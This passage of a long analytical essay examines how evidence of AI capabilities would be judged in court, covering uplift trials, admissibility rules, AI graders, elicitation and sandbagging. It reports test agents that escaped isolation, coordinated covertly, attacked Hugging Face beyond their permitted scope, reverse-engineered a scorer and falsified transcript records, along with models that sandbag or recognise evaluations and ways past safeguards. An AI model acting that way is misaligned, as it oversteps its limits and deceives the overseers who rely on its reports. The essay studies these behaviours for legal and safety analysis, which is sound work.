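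Success half the time would surely count as "able" under the example offence, but it is less clear that it would be enough under a law against models that can "automate" research. If a model fails on half its tasks, somebody has to find the failures, and the defence will argue that this person is still doing the research.

Unlike much ordinary work, the tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A prosecutor relying on the 27-hour figure to prove that a model can automate AI research would have to explain that result.

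Two recent re-analyses suggest that a statute shouldn't use a time horizon as its threshold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for it hardly changed the estimated speed of progress, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 hours to 62. The trend is robust enough to inform policy, but a criminal case would depend on one model's horizon on one date, which is less certain.

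### Whether a model helps people

The Sanders bill's list of banned traits includes the capacity to help design biological weapons. To prove that a model has this capacity, the prosecution has to show that people do better with the model than with only the other resources they have. One person's success with the model doesn't prove this, because that person might have succeeded without it. Testers need a comparison group that works without the model, and enough people in both groups to detect a difference.

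Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that simulate how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

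The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

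Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial was much less able to detect an effect than intended. If the models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. A defence expert could truthfully tell a jury that the trial found no significant uplift, but not that it showed the models provided none.

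Other results from the study look better for a prosecutor. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Of those people, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was larger, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the study began, and the defence would ask why the prosecutor preferred another one.

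In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. A civil jury that accepted this estimate could find that the models helped, but a criminal jury with no other evidence should acquit.

In the trial, novices used models from mid-2025 after four hours of training. It provides little evidence about what a newer model could do for an expert, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. A prosecutor would need a trial of the model named in the charge, but the developer might replace that model before researchers could recruit people and watch them for eight weeks.

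The results were very different on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both trials' results can hold, since a person can know the right procedure and still contaminate the cells. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A statute that punished "uplift" would have to specify whether the term means better answers or better results in the lab.

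It would also have to say what to compare the model with. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the internet group, which was a sensible way to measure what AI adds. But a developer on trial would point out that its customers could have used a rival's model instead. If that model was equally good, the developer's own may have added nothing.

### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

With a real attack, there is no question of whether the test resembled reality. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California is now suing OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the break-in grew out of a test called ExploitGym. In that test, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof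 of success.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the company's server return files. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines, and by the following morning the agents had reached private records and code.

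For the example offence, this is strong evidence that the agents acted without human help. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the flaw specified in their task. It is also good evidence that they could find and exploit flaws, although somebody from Hugging Face would have to testify that the flaws were previously unknown. The defence could use the exposed credentials to argue that the company was not "well defended".

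A prosecutor would have serious difficulty proving the element of deployment. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They also concluded that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone. The prosecutor would have to persuade the jury that the joint work of hundreds of agents, most of them copies of another model, showed what the public model was "able" to do.

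The incident also shows that a score can be weak evidence of what a model can do. Within hours, the agents had worked out the formula that generated the flags, so they could produce the right answer for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit these answers because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and an agent that submitted a computed flag would have passed. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so a score much above 70% would have been a sign of cheating.

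Impossible tasks also weaken the evidence from failures. If 70 of the 200 runs with plain prompts in the example test had been on impossible targets, the result would be zero successes in 130 runs, and the upper limit on the success rate would rise from 1.5% to about 2.3%. Once agents can share answers, their runs are no longer independent, so none of the intervals would be valid.

Cheating isn't confined to this incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found it in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If each success in the example test had the same 16% chance of being a cheat, the chance that at least one of the three was a cheat would be about 41%. Reading the transcripts would usually catch this, but perhaps not always. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined,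 making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Establishing even this much took three investigators six days over three visits to OpenAI's offices, and about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. No one could read all that, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The copies made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that the copies had lied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such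 an incident could take weeks or months. The defence would be entitled to ask which findings a person had checked.

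## Would a judge let a jury hear the expert evidence?

In the example test, the prosecution's expert gave the model added tools, and it broke into a test system in 3 of 200 runs. The jury will hear about those three successes only if the judge decides that the expert's method was reliable. In federal court, the judge usually decides this before the trial, often after a hearing where both sides call experts. The judge can admit the evidence without agreeing with the expert's conclusion.

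### The federal rule

For most of the twentieth century, American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the technique lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. A judge applying *Frye* could "essentially count heads" in the field, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a National Academies chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which many federal judges consult.

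The Supreme Court gave judges a harder job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects. It held that judges must examine the method themselves, and it listed five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, or has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often it goes wrong
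- whether standards control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and judges can consider others. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the decision would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

When the Bendectin case went back to the Ninth Circuit, that court also asked whether the experts had done their research independently or for the lawsuit. The experts had done it for the lawsuit, hadn't published it in a journal, and hadn't properly explained their methods. On this reasoning, a test that a developer ran to decide whether to release its model has an advantage over one that a hired expert designed after the indictment. The hired expert could reduce that advantage by following a published procedure.

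In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed chemicals called PCBs for his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received huge doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An AI expert who watched a model break into an unguarded test system and concluded that it could break into a bank would invite the same objection. The Court also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same capability assessment, and both could survive appeal.

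*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert evidence to experts who rely on skill and experience. A tyre analyst had concluded, mainly by looking at and feeling a burst tyre, that a defect caused the blowout. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and said that experts must be as rigorous in court as they would be at work. The same would apply to a red-teamer, who looks for dangerous behaviour without a fixed script. She could show the jury what the model did, but before giving a wider opinion about its abilities, she would have to explain how her experience supports that opinion.

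Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required the party offering an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, the method is reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of that method to the case. The last requirement also stops experts from claiming more than their method supports. Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* explains that the judiciary amended the rule because many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh.

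The rule applies to the defence too. If a defence expert wants to tell the jury that the model's failure in all 200 runs with plain prompts proves it can't do the task, the defence has to show that this opinion is reliable.

### The example test, factor by factor

Part of the example test is easy to check. The expert can run it on an old model that plainly lacks the skill, to see whether the scorer reports break-ins that never happened. Skilled human hackers can attack the same systems to confirm that a break-in is possible. But it is much harder to check whether success in the laboratory predicts success against a well-defended company, because some companies would have to let the model attack their live systems, and few are likely to volunteer.

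Peer review of AI testing is patchy. Academic conferences review many papers on the subject, but developers usually publish results for their newest models in their own reports. Testers also have good reason to keep their tasks secret, since future models might learn the answers if the tasks were published. An expert could publish the method and withhold the tasks. A judge would probably accept that, because *Daubert* does not strictly require publication.

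The error rate is the weakest point. The judge needs to know how often the method gives a positive result for a model that lacks the ability. The expert may offer the confidence interval around 3 in 200, but this only describes the uncertainty from having a limited number of runs. It would be the same if the scorer had mistaken three failures for successes. The expert could estimate the scorer's error rate by having people check its decisions, but has no error rate for the step from test systems to real ones.

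Testers share software for running these assessments, and several institutes publish advice, but no widely adopted standard sets how many attempts a model should get, which tools it may use or whether a partial break-in counts. Expert evidence would be much easier to defend if the expert wrote down these choices before the first run instead of making them after seeing the results.

Whether the method is generally accepted depends on how broadly the judge describes it. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all give models tools and a goal and record what happens, so that practice is easy to defend as generally accepted. There is much less agreement that any particular set of tasks measures the ability to break into well-defended systems.

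I expect most judges to admit the testimony if the expert only says that the model broke into these test systems three times in 200 runs and explains how.

The judge might well stop the expert from saying that the model is "able" to break into well-defended systems in general. Maryland's highest court set a similar limit in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). It held that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's gun, because the science supported only the weaker opinion that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun. Another objection to the 40 successes after further training is that they may be the results of a different model from the one the developer released.

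### How courts treated DNA software

Judges have already had to decide whether to trust complicated software whose results could be used to convict someone, such as "probabilistic genotyping" programs. When several people have touched an object, their DNA mixes, and an analyst may be unable to separate it by eye. These programs compare possible explanations of the mixture and calculate how strongly it points to a particular person.

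The leading case is *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021). Police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a previous conviction for a serious crime, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. The pistol carried skin cells from three people, and the third had contributed only 7% of the DNA, about eight or nine cells. A program called STRmix calculated that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not. That figure is not the probability that he possessed the gun, because his DNA could have reached it in other ways, such as through a handshake with his roommate.

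The trial judge appointed two experts in addition to those the parties had hired. Both said STRmix was reliable in general, but one thought it was unreliable for this sample. The judge excluded the evidence, the government appealed before trial, and the Sixth Circuit reversed.

Sutton went through the *Daubert* factors. Scientists can test STRmix by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identifies them and excludes others. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, though only a few of the studies (at least two) were by people who had no part in developing it. In one study, researchers compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them, and STRmix excluded those people 99.1% of the time. Most of its mistakes came with low ratios, far below 49 million. The laboratory had also followed guidelines from a group sponsored by the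 FBI. Sutton wrote that disputes about whether the testing was adequate were generally "grist for adversarial examination, not grounds for exclusion".

A defence lawyer could now reply that this sentence predates the 2023 amendment, under which judges must not leave reliability to the jury. The reply may fail. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the Third Circuit required the government to prove that the evidence was more likely than not reliable, and still upheld the admission of results from TrueAllele, a rival program. The government had identified 42 validation studies, and five other programs had given similar results for the same gun. A study by TrueAllele's founder and Virginia's forensic laboratory had found a false-positive rate of 0.005%. "TrueAllele may not be perfect, but most science is not," Bove wrote. He also did not object to analysts having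 to choose some of the program's settings, and left the alleged flaws to cross-examination.

These decisions would encourage a prosecutor with a capability assessment, but the evidence behind the DNA programs was much stronger. A laboratory can make thousands of mixtures for which it knows the right answer, while AI testers have no comparable supply of models whose true abilities they already know. DNA laboratories also use the same program for years, so one court can learn from another's ruling. A ruling on last year's hacking test might be little help in assessing this year's. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of the judges' manual, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn that courts will have to examine each AI system and its use rather than simply rely on precedent.

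The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took a stricter approach in its 2016 report on forensic methods. It asked separately whether studies show that a method works at all and whether the examiner applied it properly in the case. For the first question, it wanted studies that tested examiners on samples with known answers, so that researchers could measure how often the examiners were wrong. It did not accept experience or professional confidence as a substitute for such studies. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, but warned that its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another.

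PCAST considered DNA software promising but thought the published studies supported it only within limits. For a three-person mixture, the minor contributor in question had to account for at least 20% of the DNA. The 7% in Gissantaner's case was well below that. Jo-Anne Bright, one of STRmix's developers, and colleagues answered PCAST in 2018 with results from 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures, including many harder ones.

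The example test would not meet PCAST's standard today. To meet it, the test's supporters would need to send several models to several laboratories, without telling the testers what each model could do, and compare the reports with answers established some other way. *Gissantaner* is probably the better guide to what a federal judge would do, but jurors should want answers to PCAST's questions.

Judges can be strict when the evidence is thin. *A Recipe for Exclusion* (Brothers, Drosick and colleagues, 2026) discusses a federal decision from March 2026 that excluded experts in the baby food litigation. That was a civil case, and critics have long complained that judges examine civil plaintiffs' experts more closely than prosecutors' forensic witnesses.

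### State courts and England

A state prosecutor might face a different test. Florida, where prosecutors are investigating OpenAI, has used *Daubert* since 2019, but New York still uses *Frye*. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted results from a DNA program without a hearing on general acceptance. New York City's medical examiner had developed the program and was its only user, so the court gave the office's approval little weight. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the court upheld the admission of results from TrueAllele, another DNA program, after the trial judge had held such a hearing.

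For AI, it is hard to decide whose acceptance counts. The people who know most about capability assessments often work for developers, which might one day be defendants or benefit from a rival's conviction. A judge could also consider the views of computer security specialists, who know what a well-defended system looks like, and experts in measurement, who may never have tested an AI model. This broader group would probably be harder to satisfy, but its agreement would mean more.

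The field's youth is also a problem. If a judge required experts to have accepted the exact test, prosecutors could almost never use a new one, and by the time a test was accepted, the latest models might pass it too easily for the result to mean much. A judge could instead ask whether experts accept the steps of isolating the target, giving the model a goal and verifying the break-in. That seems a sensible way to assess the claim that the break-in happened, but it doesn't establish that experts accept the test as a measure of what the model could do elsewhere.

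California courts apply the standard from *People v. Kelly* (1976) to evidence from new scientific techniques. The prosecution must show that the technique is generally accepted, that the witness is a qualified expert and that the tester followed correct procedures in the case. *Kelly* was about identifying people from recordings of their voices. The main witness for the technique was a police officer who led a voice identification unit, and the court doubted that someone who had built a career on the method could judge its acceptance impartially. The defence could raise the same objection to an evaluator who testifies that the field accepts the test she designed.

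California judges must also exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, an expert compared a small dental implant company with the industry's largest companies and estimated its lost profits at up to a billion dollars. A judge might likewise exclude the opinion of an expert who extrapolated from three laboratory break-ins to attacks on the national power grid.

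England has no direct equivalent of *Daubert*, but its common law requires an expert to be qualified, to tell the jury something outside its ordinary knowledge and to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis for the opinion. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found that courts were admitting expert evidence too readily and proposed a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, but the senior judiciary put much of the proposal into the Criminal Practice Directions.

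Under these directions, judges should consider the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether the expert has allowed for the margin of uncertainty. They should also consider whether other specialists have reviewed the material, where the expert's view falls within the range of opinion and whether the expert departed from established practice without good reason. The Criminal Procedure Rules require the expert's report to contain what the court needs to assess reliability, and to summarise any range of opinion. Experts owe their first duty to the court, whoever is paying them.

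An expert on the example test could satisfy much of this by reporting the interval and admitting that others would have chosen different tasks. English judges may also tolerate the lack of an error rate. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal allowed experts who could not provide statistics to give opinions on mixed DNA samples, provided that the jury understood the limits, though PCAST would not have accepted this.

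### When an AI model marks the test

Some tests have too many runs, or too much text in each, for people to grade them all. Testers therefore often give another AI model the record of each run, along with written criteria, and ask it whether the run succeeded. The grader might check that the tested model really broke into a system and didn't copy an answer, or score work with no single right answer, such as a research proposal.

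If the expert tested the grader on 200 runs that people had confirmed were failures, and it marked all 200 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its rate of false passes would still be about 1.5%, enough to explain all three successes in the example test. With 3,000 confirmed failures and no mistakes, the limit would fall to about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of three or more false passes in 200 failed runs is about one in 900. The 40 successes are less doubtful, because even a 1.5% error rate would account for only about three of them.

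People can easily read the records of three successes, but doing so helps less when the element of the offense is a matter of degree. If a prosecutor used an AI grader to show that a model "greatly" accelerates research, the expert would have to validate the grader against human specialists, who may disagree with one another.

An expert who relies on an AI grader has to show that the grader is reliable, because Rule 702 covers the tools behind an expert's opinion. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He sees a gap when the witness isn't an expert, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

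The federal committee on evidence rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707. Under the May 2025 wording that Law360 quotes, the rule would apply when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and that evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The published version exempted "simple scientific instruments", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in opposing the rule. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But Furman reports that others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

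The committee's May 2026 redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It kept the four requirements and added a duty to notify the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee did not put this version out for comment, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Rule 707 is not in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

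Even if it became law, Rule 707 would cover only part of the evidence in a capability trial. The grader's verdict that a run succeeded resembles an expert's opinion. The commands the tested model typed are closer to the rounds fired by Olofson's rifle, because the prosecution offers them to show what happened. A technician might be able to present those commands without an expert, but the jury would probably need one to understand them.

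A federal judge in California may soon rule on an expert who used a language model as a grader. In a copyright suit against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, a group of authors rely on his work, which used the grader to help assess whether the companies' model had memorised their books and styles. The companies argue that he merely prompted ChatGPT and parroted its answers (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in August that his method easily passes what they called a low bar for admissibility (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). That argument is risky after the 2023 amendment.

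PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reported in October that Judge Charles Breyer would hear motions on 18 December to exclude two experts. His decision could show what a judge expects someone to do before relying on an AI grader, though a ruling in a civil copyright case would not bind a criminal court.

### What is left for the jury

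Once the judge has found the method reliable enough, the jury decides how much most of its remaining weaknesses matter. The defence can ask why the expert chose these 20 systems, why there were only 200 runs and who paid for the work, and it can call its own expert to say that the test was too easy. These challenges would not normally keep the evidence out. A judge is more likely to exclude testimony if the expert can't explain how the grader reached its decisions, kept no record of the runs or wants to give an opinion about systems that the test did not resemble.

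A judge who thinks the method is 60% likely to be reliable should find that it meets the standard in Rule 702, but 60% is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The defence may therefore fail to exclude the evidence at the hearing and still win the trial with the same arguments.

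## How hard should the testers have tried to bring the capability out?

In the example test, the expert recorded no break-ins in 200 runs with plain prompts, 3 with added tools and 40 after further training, all from the same model. AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance. If the expert does too little of it, the score will understate what the model can do, and a guilty developer may go free. If she does too much, she may testify about an ability that she gave the model herself.

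Testers can start with plain prompts, then write better ones, allow more attempts, add tools, remove the model's refusals and finally train it further. Each change makes the test more like the work of a determined attacker and less like what an ordinary customer gets. A developer's lawyer could object to every one of these changes, just as Olofson's lawyer could complain that the government's expert had switched ammunition.

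### Prompts and repeated attempts

Plain prompts are the kind an ordinary user might type. A success with them is the hardest result for the defence to attack, because nobody can say that the testers supplied the ability. If the model fails with plain prompts, as it did here, the prosecutor can only argue that a skilled attacker would have prompted it differently.

Better prompts explain the task more clearly, include worked examples or tell the model to plan before it acts. If the model succeeds with a better prompt, that suggests its earlier failures came from poor instructions. The defence will ask whether the prompt contained hints, since a model that is told what type of flaw to look for has less to find on its own. It will also ask how many prompts the expert tried. If 20 useless prompts each had a 5% chance of looking helpful by luck, the chance that at least one would is 64%. The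 expert can address this by using one set of systems to choose the prompt and reporting the results from another.

Even irrelevant prompts can change a model's score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. To their surprise, some apparently random prompts raised the scores of ordinary models.

Giving a model more time and more attempts makes a big difference on some tests and hardly any on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. They measured the budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, increasing the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised the average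 score by 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. Both gains varied widely between models. Larger budgets added only 1.3 points on a test of command-line work and 0.3 points on tests of software engineering and medicine. Letting the models submit more than one answer added between 6.4 and 17.3 points on these five benchmarks.

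The hacking results matter most for the example offence. The UK AI Security Institute, where McFadyen works, gave ten models 71 exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at that limit. A prosecutor could use this to argue that even a generous test understated what the models could do. A developer could answer that "able" doesn't mean able with unlimited tokens.

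The defence should also ask how the model found out whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. Real research problems have no answer key, so the use of such feedback would be a good objection under a law against automated research. The objection is weaker under the example offence, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

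McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of the submitted answers was right. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. If a person has to pick the right answer out from among 30 wrong ones, the defence can argue that the person supplied part of the capability.

### Tools and refusals

Real hackers use software to scan networks and test for flaws, so a test without such tools is weak evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. The software around a model can also keep notes for it, run its commands and let it recover from mistakes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, which found that differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain agentic tasks than differences between versions of a model.

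Three successes against none are too few to show that the tools helped. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.25. The expert would have needed six successes against none to get below the usual 5% threshold.

The three break-ins still count, because the prosecutor has to prove that the model can break in, not that the tools were the reason it did.

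The defence might then claim that the tools, rather than the model, were responsible for the successes. The expert can check this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model, or by running them from a simple script with no model. If the script also gets in three times in 200, the model probably contributed little. The defence can also point to the words "without step-by-step human help". If the testers' software splits an attack into 12 steps and gives them to the model one at a time, the people who wrote it have arguably given that help in advance.

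Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block such requests. Testers can use a version without these safeguards or look for wording that gets past them. This helps the prosecutor because a model that refuses to attack a system may still be capable of attacking it. The defence will answer that the refusals are part of the model as deployed, and that the developer never offered anyone the version tested in the laboratory.

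A developer's defense that it released only the safe version is only as strong as the safeguards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, refers to a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the prosecutor's best evidence would be a test in which someone got past the safeguards of the live product and the model then completed the attack. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the refusals away, which makes the defense much harder to argue.

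### Did further training reveal the ability or create it?

If the further training had changed nothing, a gap as large as 40 successes against 3 would occur less than once in a billion tests, provided that the model had the same tools before and after the training and that the runs were independent. The defence would do better to accept that the training made a difference and argue that it created the ability.

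The machine-gun law covers weapons that someone could "readily" restore, but the example offence has no such wording. So if the training taught the model to hack, the 40 successes prove that the model could learn to hack, which the offence doesn't cover.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes judging training by what the model could practically produce beforehand, given a realistic number of attempts. Training reveals an ability if it increases the frequency of behaviour that was already within reach, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. A better score alone is not enough to tell which happened, because both kinds of training can produce it.

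They explain why with a formula for training by reward, in which a program or person scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the idealised case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. This can make a rare answer common, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, language models give almost every string of text a tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can reach within a limited budget.

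The model had already broken in three times before the training, which helps the prosecutor meet this test. The training raised the success rate from 1.5% to 20%, about a 16-fold increase in the odds, but this could reflect a fairly modest improvement. If an attack has 12 equally difficult steps and the model must get every one right, a 1.5% success rate means that it completes each step about 70% of the time, and a 20% success rate means that it does so about 87% of the time.

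The defence should ask which systems the model broke into. If all three early successes were on one system and the 40 later ones were spread over a dozen, the training may have enabled the model to break into 11 new systems. The expert could return to the untrained model and give it thousands more attempts at those 11. If it got into most of them occasionally, the ability was already there. If it failed 3,000 times in a row on one system, its success rate there would probably be below one in a thousand, and the prosecutor would struggle to argue that the training had merely revealed an existing ability.

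Testers can also give the same training to a weaker model. If the weaker model also reaches about 40 successes, the training probably supplied most of the skill. If it stays near zero, the model in the case must have contributed something important. But that may have been only an ability to learn the skill, which doesn't show that the model had the skill before the training.

The expert should also keep every training example, because the defence will want to read them. If the examples explain how to exploit flaws like those in the test, the training will seem to have taught the capability rather than brought it out. Testing the trained model on systems with different flaws would show whether it had learned more than how to exploit those particular ones.

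The amount of training matters too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, but the hidden one may need very little data to bring out. They propose measuring this difference in bits of information. As training proceeds, the expert records how many bits it takes to encode each correct answer using the model's predictions. The higher the probability the model gives that answer, the fewer bits it takes. The expert then subtracts from each count the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example, and adds up the results.

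Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, and the number of bits per answer falls from 3 to 1. If it drops to 1 after the first ten examples, the bits above that final level total about 20. If it falls steadily over all 100, they total about 100. A small total suggests that the ability was already present. But Donoway and colleagues also show that one example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty, and they rely on proofs and toy models. An expert would therefore have little support for telling a jury that teaching begins at a certain number of bits.

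In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, one team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Typing the password therefore showed how much of each model's ability was hidden. Training on a single worked example restored the full performance of both models. But on a set of hacking exercises, it raised one model's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. An expert who didn't have the password might have told a jury that all 35 points were hidden ability. The same kind of training also improved two models with no hidden ability by 10 points each on one of the tests.

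### When a low score may mislead

A model may also do worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Test instructions often have a recognisable style, and the computer systems used in tests can look artificial. A model that has learned these signs may behave differently when it sees them. If it scores below its real ability as a result, researchers call this sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag. A model might also sandbag by accident, when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it, or because the model pursues a goal of its own.

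The defence will rely on the 200 failed runs with plain prompts, but these are weaker evidence of inability if the model could tell it was being tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Those tests concerned behaviour rather than ability, but a capability assessment could have the same problem.

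A prosecutor who blames a model's failure on sandbagging needs evidence of it. Otherwise any failure could be counted as sandbagging, and no test result could help the accused. In Taylor's contest, a second team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. After up to 160 hours, without being allowed to train the models, the team classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

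The team's mistakes would help a defence lawyer. One innocent model was a copy of a small, weak model, padded to look bigger, so the investigators expected more from it and found its repeated failures suspicious. An AI agent that helped them read the transcripts flagged another innocent model's score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half.

Monitoring the models' internal activity worked better on one of the sandbagging models, but it also raised false alarms. Training on one correct example was the most useful method. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Training that only removed refusals didn't help, so an expert can't rule out sandbagging just by testing a version that never refuses.

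### What testers say is enough

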